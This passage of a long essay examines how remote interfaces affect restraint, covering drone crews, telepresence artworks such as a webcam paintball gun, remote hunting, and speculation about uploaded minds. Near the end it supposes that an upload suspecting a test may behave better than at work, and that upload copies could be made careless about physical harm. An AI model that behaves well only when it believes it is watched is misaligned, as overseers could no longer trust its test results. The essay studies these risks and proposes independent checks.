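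The same article reports that participating units killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. This does not show that points made operators less restrained, because the rise could reflect more drones or heavier fighting, and enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets. Points are more likely to affect restraint when a soldier may be trying to surrender, or when the operator cannot tell whether someone is a soldier. Video checks could discourage abuse, but only if the video includes the moment when a soldier raises his hands. Researchers could compare how units handle such cases before and after officials change the number of points a kill earns.

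Scores do not have to encourage killing. The squadrons Blair and House describe also kept a kind of score, but they gave the top mark to strikes that harmed no civilians.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

The aborted RAF strike shows that a remote crew can call off an attack to spare a stranger it has barely seen, and the Kherson attacks show that seeing a civilian clearly does not always prevent an attack. These cases don't show how often either happens.

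Mistakes tend to leave more evidence than acts of restraint. The Uruzgan strike left bodies and wrecked vehicles, and led to an official inquiry. An aborted strike leaves nothing to investigate, and some crew members who told Campo they had avoided killing had hidden it from their superiors. But armies have reasons to publicise restraint and conceal mistakes, which skews the record towards restraint.

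Suppose that crews face 1,000 doubtful shots in a year, hold back from 950 and kill civilians in ten of the other 50. If journalists learn of all ten of those strikes but only two of the 950 aborted ones, the crews will look reckless. A much more reckless force might hold back from only 100 shots and kill civilians in 200 of the other 900. If it concealed 190 of those 200 strikes and journalists again learned of two aborted ones, the public record would look the same.

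Measuring how often strikes harm civilians requires a count of all strikes, or a fair sample of them, including those that harmed no civilians. Measuring how often crews show restraint would also require a count of the shots they decided not to take. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites one study that compared drones with conventional strike aircraft in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 and found that drones were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties. That is much better evidence than a handful of famous cases, but it does not isolate the effect of remoteness on conscience, because drone crews may have had different training or flown different missions.

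## Whether operators believe that the far end is real

The Uruzgan crew and the operators who attacked civilians in Kherson knew that the people on their screens were real. Someone else using a remote interface may take the scene for a recording, a simulation or a hoax. His kindness will not stop him from doing harm then, because he doesn't think his actions affect anyone.

Believing that the victim is real does not guarantee restraint either. In the woodlice experiment, it held people back only at first.

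Someone who merely suspects that a scene is fake has less of an excuse than someone who is sure of it, who may be making an honest mistake. Suppose that firing a gun over the internet gives him one unit of amusement and would cause a real victim 100 units of pain. If there is a 1% chance that the victim is real, the expected pain already equals the amusement. Someone who cares about other people and has no better reason to fire should therefore usually not do so when he is unsure whether the scene is fake.

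### A banknote that might have been real

Goldberg (2000), an engineer and artist, describes in *The Robot in the Garden* how he and his colleagues tested a web page that let strangers dig in a sandbox with a robot arm. In August 1994, one user emailed him to say he didn't believe it was real because the entire site would be easy to fake, and Goldberg admitted that it would.

He and four colleagues made this doubt the subject of *Legal Tender*, a website that opened in 1996. According to the Archive of Digital Art, the site showed visitors two $100 bills, one genuine and one counterfeit. (The artists' statement, by Goldberg, Paulos and colleagues, mentions a $20 bill.) A visitor registered with an email address and received a password, a randomly chosen patch of one bill and a list of experiments, which included burning and puncturing it. The site then displayed the federal law against defacing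 banknotes. If the visitor clicked "proceed", a robot carried out the experiment and the site showed the result.

Afterwards, the site asked visitors whether they believed the bill and the experiment were real. Almost all said no, according to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote an essay for Goldberg's book. He gives no figures.

Their answers are hard to interpret. Since one of the two bills was counterfeit, about half the visitors would have been right to doubt their bill, even if they trusted the robot. They also answered after they had damaged the bill and the site had just told them that this was a crime, so they had a reason to say they thought it was fake.

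Alvin Goldman, another philosopher in the collection, says the same visitors happily defaced the money despite the warning. He takes this as a sign that people often care less about what they do online. The clicks alone don't show whether his explanation or Dreyfus's is right, because someone who cares about the law but thinks the bill is fake will click the same button as someone who thinks it is real and doesn't care. The artists could have learned more by asking visitors to bet on whether the robot existed before letting them choose an experiment.

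### A month in front of a paintball gun

Unlike burning a banknote, firing a paintball at a man hurts someone. For his work *Domestic Tension*, the Iraqi-born artist Wafaa Bilal moved into a room in a Chicago gallery for a month in May 2007. An American strike had killed his brother in Iraq three years earlier. Visitors to Bilal's website could watch him by webcam, chat with him or shoot him with a robotic paintball gun, as Rhizome's *Shoot an Iraqi* reported at the time.

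Momus' *Artists in Isolation* (2020) reports more than 65,000 shots from 132 countries, Sharjah Art Foundation's *Domestic Tension* reports 60,000 from 128 countries, and NYU Tisch's *Wafaa Bilal Illuminates the Politically Absurd* reports 70,000. At 65,000 shots, the gun fired on average once every 40 seconds, day and night.

Hackers had programmed the gun to fire constantly for some of the time, so the 65,000 shots were not all separate decisions to hurt a man. Most shots also missed. The blogger Murphy recalls that Bilal mostly stayed below the gun's aim, and Momus says that paintballs hit Bilal several hundred times, or roughly once in every hundred shots, so pressing the button usually just put more yellow paint on a wall. Some people may have fired because they doubted that anyone was in danger, and others because they assumed that an artist who had set up the gun himself had agreed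 to be shot.

The shooting was heaviest on Memorial Day, when Americans commemorate their war dead. If some of the shooters were angry at an Iraqi, they presumably believed he was real and shot partly because of that belief. But many people may simply have been at home for the public holiday.

Other users, who called themselves the Virtual Human Shield, protected Bilal by repeatedly clicking the "left" button so that the gun pointed away from him. According to Momus, many of them had felt chastened or even guilty about shooting him after spending time chatting with him. Some onlookers complained that the Shield was spoiling the point of the work.

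The chat probably helped these users believe that the man was real, since a recording could not have answered their questions. But it also let them get to know him, and they may have stopped shooting because they liked him. An experiment could separate the two effects. Some users would chat with the man in the room, while others would only see him hold up a card with a word they had just typed. If the card reduced the shooting as much as a conversation did, belief that he was real would be the likely reason.

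Chat is weaker evidence that the other party is human than it was in 2007, because programs are now harder to recognise. In Goldberg's collection, Judith Donath describes a woman who met a program called Julia in an online game. The woman first took Julia for a boring person, then for someone with a mental disability, and realised that Julia was a program only when it repeated some answers word for word.

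Even users who were sure that Bilal existed saw only part of what they were doing to him. MENA Prison Forum's *Domestic Tension* points out that the virtual experience became physical for him alone. Long after the month was over, his PTSD returned and he couldn't sleep without medication, but the people who had fired the gun could not see any of that through the webcam.

### Hunting by web link

In 2005, John Lockwood, founder of the Texas business Live-Shot, began offering remote hunts of real animals on a ranch near San Antonio. Customers watched through a camera, aimed a rifle on a motorised mount and fired it from a computer. Lockwood said that this would allow people with disabilities to hunt.

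Virginia and Texas were among the first states to ban the practice, and within about three years more than thirty had done so. Animal welfare groups called it cruel, partly because a distant customer could wound an animal and be unable to follow it. Many hunters opposed it too, as did the National Rifle Association and Safari Club International. They argued that a hunter should be outdoors, making an effort, and that the animal should have a fair chance to escape. Some lawmakers also worried that a stranger firing a rifle remotely could hit someone the camera didn't show.

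None of these objections depends on the customer doubting that the deer is real. He probably wanted to shoot a real animal, so believing in the deer was a reason to pull the trigger, as believing in the target may have been for some of the people shooting at Bilal. The bans are weak evidence of how remote hunters behave, because hardly anyone had hunted this way when the states acted. They are better evidence of what people thought remote hunting lacked, chiefly the hunter's physical presence.

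### What telepresence leaves out

Dreyfus also thinks physical presence matters, but his subject is how we know that something is there. Goldberg calls the study of knowledge gained at a distance "telepistemology", and divides it into a technical part, about whether remote devices give us knowledge, and a moral part, about how to act through them. The technical part raises a doubt that goes back to the seventeenth century, when Descartes treated the senses as unreliable channels to the mind and asked how he could be sure of anything beyond it. By the late twentieth century, most philosophers had stopped taking this doubt seriously. Dreyfus thinks remote devices could make it seem reasonable again, because their users really do have to infer what is happening from a screen.

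Dreyfus starts with what he calls "grip". Someone handling an object keeps adjusting his hands and eyes to it without thinking, and it responds at once. A robot that responds after a delay doesn't allow this, so its user feels like a spectator. In keyhole surgery the surgeon gets a response in real time, and Dreyfus thinks that doubts about whether the patient is real then seem merely academic.

Good control can't be enough to convince an operator that the far end is real, because a flight simulator provides it too. Catherine Wilson imagines one person steering a real racing car by joystick and screen while another plays a game, and says their experiences could be identical. A pilot in a perfect simulator remembers climbing into it, which is how she knows that she is not flying. Wilson also argues that people feel real emotions about things they know to be fictional. If she is right, an operator's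 racing heart doesn't prove that he believes his target is real.

Dreyfus next suggests that things seem real to us partly because our bodies are always ready for dangerous surprises, and that someone controlling a robot from home has nothing to fear. He treats *Legal Tender* as a failed attempt to create a sense of risk. But its visitors felt safe because they didn't believe in the bill, so the example doesn't show that safety causes disbelief. A surgeon operating from another room is also safe, yet has no doubt that the patient exists.

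Dreyfus considers the presence of another person's body most important. He doubts that people could learn how far to trust each other by shaking robotic hands, and is sure that a hug from a robot arm would not do what hugs do. John Canny and Eric Paulos are more optimistic about touch. They describe Datamitt, a 1993 device with one metal tube in California and another in New York. When someone put a hand in one tube and squeezed, the person at the other end felt pressure, and even this crude signal engaged people.

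Datamitt also fooled at least one of its users. Richard Wallace, who was running the New York end, secretly took a break and rewired the device to send the signal from California back after a delay. A woman in California said she felt very close to the person in New York, but she was feeling her own squeezes. So touch can make someone feel that an absent person is there.

### Whether a correct belief is knowledge

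For Goldman, whether a user knows that a scene is real depends on whether their way of forming beliefs can distinguish real scenes from fake ones, not on how real the scene feels. Suppose a driver passes the only real barn in an area full of painted facades. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of a facade, so Goldman denies that he knows it. The same could apply to visitors to the Telegarden, a real garden in Austria that people tended with a robot over the internet. If many similar sites show old recordings, a visitor can be right that a marigold has just sprouted and still not know it.

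Goldman does not settle which fakes should count. The driver's problem is the facades nearby, but a fake website can be anywhere. Goldman also considers the view that knowledge depends on what is at stake. A man who remembers that his bank was open two Saturdays ago may say he knows it will open this Saturday, but if a large cheque will bounce unless he is right, he may admit that he doesn't know.

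When there is a gun at the far end, high stakes make it harder for the user to know that the man on the screen is real, and also harder to know that he isn't. A user who knows neither has good reason not to fire, since shooting a real man is much worse than sparing an imaginary one. A user can also be morally engaged without settling Goldman's question. A member of the Virtual Human Shield who believed Bilal was real and protected him was morally engaged, no matter how many other webcams were fake.

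Michael Idinopulos and Jeff Malpas reply to the worry about screens in opposite ways. Idinopulos points out that when we see a tree through spectacles, we don't infer that it exists from an image on the lenses. He thinks a well-designed remote interface could likewise let users simply see the distant object. It may feel that way to an experienced operator, but a good forgery would feel the same.

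Malpas thinks we can understand things on a screen only because we already deal directly with things around us, such as the screen itself. So doubts about a video need not spread to everything else, and the user can check it against what is within reach. He also expects people to give less weight to what they learn online. That is sensible when they are reading rumours, but when they are operating a remote-controlled gun, it is dangerous for anyone at the far end. Donath finds it disturbing that people can do real harm to someone they know almost nothing about, especially if they think the scene is not real.

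### What supplies belief

Drone crews insist that their work is not a game, and they have far more reason to believe that their targets are real than Bilal's visitors had to believe that he was.

| Source of belief | *Legal Tender* | *Domestic Tension* | Live-Shot | Reaper crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the user's own actions | The result of one experiment | Live video and chat | Live video from a camera the user can aim | Hours of video from a camera the crew can aim |
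| Confirmation from elsewhere | Little | Press coverage and a public gallery | Staff at the ranch | Troops, other aircraft and intelligence reports |
| Accountability | An email address and a legal warning | Almost none | The customer pays and is known to the business | Names, recordings and possible inquiries |
| What the user could lose | A fine or prison, if the warning is genuine | Almost nothing | The fee | A career, or the lives of friendly troops |

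Answers are most convincing when the user asks for something a forger could not have prepared. Albert Borgmann says real things are inexhaustibly rich, so we can always look closer or further along, while an electronic version has limits. A Reaper crew that follows a stranger through a town for six hours has tested the scene far more thoroughly than someone who burns one patch of a banknote. But Datamitt's echo also returned the woman's squeezes, so it helps to vary the test. For example, she could have asked the person in New York to squeeze three times when she squeezed once.

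Confirmation that a scene is real is more convincing when it doesn't come from whoever made the picture. Thomas Campanella suggests checking whether the light in a webcam image matches the time of day at that place. The legal warning in *Legal Tender* could not provide independent confirmation, because anyone who suspected that the site was fake could suspect that the warning was fake too. A Reaper crew hears from soldiers who can see the same valley without its camera. However, Uruzgan showed that a crew receiving such reports can be certain that people are there but wrong about who they are.

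Accountability can give operators evidence that the far end is real. A crew that needs a general's approval and a lawyer's advice before a strike has reason to believe that the figure on the screen is a person, since a video game requires neither. Accountability can also restrain operators who aren't convinced. A user who thought Bilal was probably an actor in an old recording might still have refused to shoot if the user's employer could see who had fired each shot.

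The effect of stakes on belief is less predictable. Some Telegarden users cared enough to find "plant-sitters" when they went on holiday, and people who care that much have a reason to notice a fake. But someone who has already pressed the button may prefer to think that the scene was fake. The timing of researchers' questions about belief therefore matters, because doubt that would have been honest before the act could be an excuse afterwards.

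Drone crews get most of this support from one institution. They also train in simulators, where orders, radio voices and video can all resemble those of a real mission. In the invented case of the trainee whose instructors secretly switched his simulator to a live aircraft, almost everything that normally leads a crew to believe a target is real would have led him to believe it was simulated. The only other evidence would have been on the screen, and he had learned to treat what he saw there as an exercise.

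## Whether an uploaded mind would stay attentive to harm in the physical world

The trainee could at least climb out of the simulator afterwards and ask his instructors what he had been flying. An uploaded mind would have to ask through a device, and the answer would come back through one too. The worry about such a mind goes like this:

1. An uploaded mind can perceive and change the physical world only through channels.
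2. Acting through channels weakens moral engagement.
3. So an uploaded mind would become less morally engaged with harm in the physical world.

The argument that an upload would be less morally engaged because it depends on "channels" uses the word in two senses. An upload depends on channels if the word covers anything that carries signals, including a good robot hand. But the evidence that channels weaken moral engagement comes mostly from video links and blurred pictures. The conclusion follows only if an upload's eyes and hands would work more like a drone crew's monitor than like a human body.

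### How close anyone is to uploading a mind

There is no uploaded human to study, so any claim about how one would behave is conjecture. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the inner workings of a brain, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. Such a model might also describe an injury with horror because the diarist once did, but that would be little evidence that the diarist's conscience had survived.

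Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, presents a map of a male fruit fly's whole brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of its neurons.

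A wiring map alone cannot reproduce a working brain, because it leaves out details such as the exact strength and delay of each connection. In March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the company Eon Systems, nevertheless announced *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. He had connected a simple model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the result. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure for an earlier version of the brain model, which had no body. Their figure meant that 91% of 164 experimental predictions were right, so it probably does not measure how well Andregg's fly behaves. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model could control a body when it seemed to lack a spinal cord. Even Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, objected to the "upload" label and asked for agreed standards in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the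 brain emulation community*.

After the September map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". One fly seemed to be slashing blocks in time to music, but its developer had overtrained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw. An upload could likewise appear to pay attention to people while almost ignoring them.

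A Stanford team also plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans can't pick out single neurons, so the result would be a simulation. The Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed to the 2025 report, thinks emulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away". AI might shorten the wait, since software already traces most of the wiring.

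Today's brain models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that affects mood, learning and perception, and this gap matters particularly for conscience. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the first detailed plan for building an upload, consider it probably crucial to get neuromodulation right. An early upload that lacked it might recognise that it had injured a man but feel little about it. Judging by the drone crew member who felt "absolutely cold", the upload might still be careful, but nobody knows whether it would stay careful for years.

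### A body with its brain elsewhere

In the story *Where Am I?* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines that surgeons remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat in Houston and connect it by radio to all the nerves it used to reach. The surgeons call this "a mere stretching of the nerves". When he looks at his brain through the glass, he tries to think of himself as floating in the vat, stared at by his own eyes, but he can't. "Here" still means the place where his body is. He feels that he is in Houston only later, when the radio links fail while his body is deep underground in Oklahoma.

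In Daniel Dennett's "Where Am I?", the narrator sees and touches everything through a device, yet the story gives no reason to expect him to care less about the people he meets. He wonders what would happen if he robbed a bank in California while his brain was in Texas. He might be a California felon with an out-of-state brain, or a Texas felon controlling an accomplice. He is a felon either way, so the radio link makes it unclear where to try him but doesn't excuse him.

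In Dennett's story, technicians have secretly made a computer copy of his brain, called Hubert. When he flips a switch that transfers control of his body from his brain to the copy, he notices nothing but the click. An upload with a good robot body would be in Hubert's position. Dennett stipulates that the copy works and the links to the body lose nothing, so the story is not evidence of what a real upload would feel. But it does show that a mind can depend entirely on such links without looking at anything like a screen.

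Human senses have gaps as well. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people accepted a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't paying direct attention to it. They also calculate that a signal travelling at the speed of light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, about as long as a fast nerve signal takes to cross the brain. So an upload running at human speed could probably use a body in the next city without noticing the delay. (Dennett's narrator has trouble following moving objects when his brain is only a few miles away, which seems too pessimistic.)

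Whether an upload gets such a body depends on what its builders choose. Sandberg and Bostrom describe two arrangements. In one, the upload controls a hardware body, which need not contain the computer running the upload. In the other, it has a simulated body in a virtual world linked to the physical one, and virtual objects can trigger physical actions. They call the virtual world the most convenient place to connect an upload with the outside world.

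Suppose an upload drives a lorry. With a hardware body, it might feel the road through the wheels and see a pedestrian's face. Dennett describes workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms and can feel how heavy and slippery a container is, as if they were in the sealed room with it. With the virtual arrangement, the upload might sit in a pleasant office and push a toy lorry across a desk, with pedestrians shown as grey pegs. It would know less about the people in front of it than a Reaper crew does. The office is more convenient, so the worry about channels could come true simply because nobody paid for a better interface.

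### What the earlier findings imply

Acting through channels doesn't always weaken moral engagement. Distance by itself made no difference in Nagel and Waldmann's experiments, and a video link led Rutchick's students to kill more ladybugs regardless of how far away they thought the killing machine was. Blurring faces made people less generous, but it didn't reliably make them more willing to sacrifice someone. Drone crews' distress over dead bystanders suggests that the screen doesn't hide everything. In Uruzgan, two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same video, and in Kherson a clear picture helped operators hunt civilians.

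Greene and colleagues' finding about personal force is harder to apply, because an upload has no muscles to supply that force. If an upload pushed someone with a motorised arm that felt like its own, it might react as a person would after shoving someone, or after pressing a switch. Other people might well think of the upload as present, since they already expect more of a distant helper whose equipment is close to the victims.

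An upload would probably become less engaged, as a person at a monitor does, if its equipment hid faces and injuries or its employer directed its attention elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether uploads would differ from drone crews in ways that make the crews a poor guide.

### Living where harm can be undone

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed description of how uploads, which he calls "ems", might live. Hanson assumes that copying minds is cheap and markets are competitive, then uses standard economics and social science to predict what would follow. His predictions are only as good as those assumptions, but they are specific enough to be useful.

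Hanson expects ems to work mostly in virtual offices and relax in beautiful virtual places where direct violence is impossible. They could also afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so an em that died might lose only five minutes of memory. A man crushed by a beam on a physical building site has no saved copy. An em that has spent decades in a world where nearly every accident is reversible might become careless with controls whose effects are permanent.

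The idea that an uploaded mind would become less attentive to physical harm is conjecture, and there is a good argument against it. A faithful copy would remember physical life, and a person who has been to a funeral doesn't need to attend one every week to know that people die. But physical life would become a shrinking share of the copy's experience. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, a hundred years of experience take about 37 days. Someone uploaded at forty would, five weeks later, have spent more than twice as long in virtual places as in physical ones. Studying drone crews can't show how that would affect a person, because they go home after every shift.

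Hanson also expects ems to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would therefore suspect that it was in a simulation, and he thinks this would make it especially loyal and reliable. That seems right if the em assumes somebody is testing it. But if most simulations are for practice or fun, the same suspicion could lead it to pull the trigger for the reason a trainee does, because it believes nobody will really be hurt.

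Biological humans might not matter much to ems. Hanson predicts that ems would feel gratitude towards them but not respect. In a talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he adds that life away from the em cities would feel painfully slow to ems and wouldn't interest them much. Gregory argues that drone crews feel closest to soldiers because soldiers can talk to them. If so, ems might care about people who are too slow to talk with them about as little as the crews cared about the Afghans on their screens.

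### A thousand times faster

How long a physical event feels to an upload is its real duration multiplied by the upload's speed. At 1,000 times human speed, some familiar events would feel like this:

| Physical event | Real duration | How long it feels |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between frames of ordinary video (30 a second) | 0.033 seconds | 33 seconds |
| A short spoken word | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes |
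| A command going out and the picture coming back, on a slow satellite link | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| The flight of a Hellfire missile | 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| A working day | 8 hours | 11 months |

The round-trip signal delay for a Reaper drone can reach about two seconds, which a crew in Nevada can cope with. An upload running at about 900 times human speed would experience that delay as half an hour. If it turned the wheel of a remote vehicle, it would have to wait that long to find out whether the vehicle had turned. It could hardly have what Dreyfus calls grip, and it would probably do something else while it waited. By the time the picture arrived, a pedestrian in it might be just one of many things the upload had been dealing with.

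A shorter link helps only a little. Hanson calculates that ems at this speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal can make that round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel like a tenth of a second to them. But to an em, a human in pain 15 kilometres away would still seem to take eight minutes to say "stop".

Body size also matters, because a fast mind needs a small body to move naturally. Hanson puts the right height at about a millimetre for this speed. To a mind in a body that small, an adult human would seem nearly three kilometres tall. It could see a shoe but not a face, unless it used another camera. It could also operate a human-sized machine, but a half-second swing of the machine's arm would feel like eight minutes.

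Ems could try to remedy this by slowing down. Hanson expects them to be able to change speed by moving to other hardware, and a slower em is cheaper to run. But while an em spent one working day among humans at their pace, its friends at the usual em speed would live through eleven months. Most ems would probably leave the work among humans to a few slow colleagues and rely on their reports. The ems relying on reports would then resemble the intermediaries in a hierarchy, whom Bandura thought most likely to disengage.

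Very slow uploads would have the opposite problem. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that early uploads may run more slowly than a brain if computing power is scarce. At a tenth of human speed, an upload would barely notice a satellite delay, but a child who took two seconds to run into the road would seem to do it in a fifth of a second. The upload could not react in time, however much it cared.

### Copying the least troubled

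In Hanson's world, employers would routinely make many copies of their best workers, which an air force can't do with its best sensor operator. Most wages would go to copies of about a thousand original people. Hanson expects those people to be conscientious, agreeable and not neurotic, because people with these traits are productive.

The reason an operator is calm matters a great deal for harm to outsiders. He may sleep well because he checks every scene thoroughly and has little to regret, or because he never notices the children. If the operator who doesn't notice also works faster, an employer who looks only at output and sick leave might copy him a million times. Conscientiousness doesn't guarantee attention to harm either, since the Uruzgan crew worked hard for hours at its job of looking for weapons.

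Copies may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three viewers has a 20% chance of missing a child at the edge of the picture. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss her 0.8% of the time. If they are identical copies in the same state watching the same picture, all three could miss her 20% of the time, and their agreement would look reassuring. Hanson expects work teams to combine different styles of thinking, at least where employers see a benefit, and this would reduce the danger.

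Many copies would also be temporary. Hanson calls them "spurs" and thinks they would do most of the work, with many of their tasks lasting an hour by their own clock. At 1,000 times human speed, that is 3.6 real seconds. A spur could order a missile launch and end before the missile had covered an eighth of its flight, and nobody would remember making the decision. Hanson thinks ems would regard such an ending as forgetting part of their own life, not as death, so the forgetting might not trouble them.

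An employer might also edit feelings directly. Hanson expects only a limited set of changes to be possible because brains are complicated, and he thinks weaker inclinations, for example toward art, sex or parenting, are more likely than the complete loss of a human capacity. An employer could presumably want less hesitation as well. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulated drugs as one way to send signals straight into an emulated brain. In Dennett's story, the narrator has to ask Houston for codeine because pills no longer reach his brain. An upload would similarly depend on whoever ran its computer, and they might give it simulated drugs without being asked.

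Tom's nightmares did nothing for the child he saw carried out of the house, but reducing distress after an act can weaken restraint before it, if Bandura is right that people hold back partly because they expect to feel guilty. An upload that knows a technician will remove its guilt tonight has one less reason to hold back this afternoon. A spur has even less reason, since it will not be there tonight to feel guilty.

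### The hopeful case

The speed that would make humans seem tedious to an upload would also give it far more time to think. The half minute in which a sensor operator can divert a missile would feel like more than eight hours, enough to study every figure in the last picture, look up the rules and argue with a colleague. In the Kabul strike, the video showed a child about two minutes before launch, which would have felt like 33 hours to an upload.

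Extra time helps only someone who uses it to look for reasons to stop. The Uruzgan crew watched the convoy for more than three hours and became more certain of its mistake. An upload with eight hours to think could construct an even more convincing argument for firing when it shouldn't. For most of that time, it would also be thinking about old images, because new ones would still arrive only as fast as the camera and the link could deliver them.

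Better senses might help more. An upload could watch through dozens of cameras at once, hear the street as well as see it, and read a number plate while still seeing the people around the car. Easy copying could even be an advantage, because an employer could give one copy the sole task of finding civilians and the power to block the strike. If orders and loyalties steer attention, as Gregory and Asaro believe, this should protect bystanders better than a sharper picture would. The copy would have to answer to someone other than the commander who wanted the strike, or its loyalties might soon change.

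Some people hope an upload would bring human values with it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some support brain emulation because machines built like human brains might be easier to align with what humans want. An upload would start with an adult's understanding of pain, promises and death, without anyone having to write it down. Hanson thinks the most deeply rooted features of the human mind, including those that support social life, would last longest.

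That is an advantage over a machine that has to learn this from scratch, but it guarantees less than it seems to. The operators in Kherson had human brains and presumably knew what an injury was. A faithful copy would keep a person's obedience, contempt and self-deception along with their sympathy. The hope is strongest for an upload of someone with a good record, working in conditions fairly similar to those in which she earned it.

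### Safeguards

If the risk comes mostly from what an upload sees and what its employer asks of it, people can change both. No trial has tested any of the measures below, though several follow from findings about human operators.

The copy of an upload that acts should be the one that sees the consequences. An employer could require each copy to keep running until the result of its act is known, and forbid software that replaces people with icons. These rules could distress the upload, since watching the aftermath seems to be part of what hurts drone crews. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed might experience one minute of it as nearly 17 hours. If it could no longer do anything to help, it could instead watch a recording at what feels like normal speed. Support from colleagues and leaders might also make watching easier to bear.

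An upload would find it harder than a drone crew to confirm that a scene is real. The crew can believe a soldier in the valley partly because his voice does not come from their own camera. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an overall software system that would manage the upload's brain, body and surroundings. Whoever controls that system could fake the picture, the soldier's voice and any label saying the scene is real. Independent confirmation would therefore require separate equipment with a different owner, and a connection to it that the upload's employer could not alter. Until it had such confirmation, the upload should treat a person on the screen as real. Mixing practice runs with live work would make this rule tiresome to follow, so the employer should keep them separate.

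An upload also needs regular contact with the people it could hurt. Some of Bilal's visitors stopped shooting after chatting with him, and crews look after soldiers who can call for help. An upload that drives lorries through a town could talk to people there each month, at their speed, and they should be able to reach it without going through its employer. For a fast upload, even one afternoon of this would mean missing months of its colleagues' lives. Employers would be tempted to send a slow copy and have it pass on a summary, but the copy that does the driving needs to be the one that talks to people.

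### Testing for missed harms and restraint

Distress would be an even worse measure for uploads than it is for drone crews, because someone could turn down an upload's distress. A test should measure how often an upload fails to notice harm and what it does when it notices. In an example with invented numbers, two operators each drive a remote machine through 200 staged scenes in which a bystander is in danger. The operators believe the scenes are real, but the bystanders are dummies.

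| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the bystander | 160 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Stopped after noticing | 152 of 160 | 152 of 190 |
| Missed harms | 20% | 5% |
| Restraint | 95% | 80% |
| Bystanders hit | 48 | 48 |

The two operators hit the same number of people for different reasons. Operator A overlooks one bystander in five but rarely drives on after seeing someone, so a better display or a second viewer would help. Operator B sees almost everyone but drives on in a fifth of those cases, which a better display would not fix. Any bad dreams they had would not help much in telling them apart.

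The test also needs scenes without a bystander, since an operator who stopped every time would otherwise get a perfect score. Some scenes should begin with a good reason to proceed, which then disappears. Others should look unlike anything in training, so that an upload can't pass by repeating a routine while hardly using its eyes, as the Beat Saber fly seemed to do.

A researcher can find out what a human operator noticed by freezing the scene at random moments and asking. With an upload, a researcher might be able to restart a copy saved just before the act and question it before it had any reason to make excuses. Hanson suggests that courts could use archived copies to clarify what an upload knew and intended. Questioning a saved copy would avoid the memory problem that affects interviews with drone crews, but it would also mean waking a person to interrogate them, which may itself be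 wrong.

The fairest comparison for an upload is the person it came from. Researchers could test that person's attentiveness to physical harm before the scan, then test the upload at human speed in a full robot body. If the scores matched, they could replace the body with a video feed and later raise the upload's speed, changing one thing at a time. They would repeat the test after the upload had spent years in virtual surroundings and after any change to its emotions. A drop in the score when the video feed replaced the body would support the worry that remote interfaces weaken attention to harm. If the score dropped only after years in virtual surroundings, that would suggest the upload's way of life was the cause.

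An upload that suspects a test may behave better than it does at work, and the simulations Hanson expects would give it good reason to suspect one. So the test results need checking against real work. Independent inspectors could review the recordings of every injury an upload caused, and of a random sample of jobs in which nobody was hurt, to see who was visible and what the upload did next.
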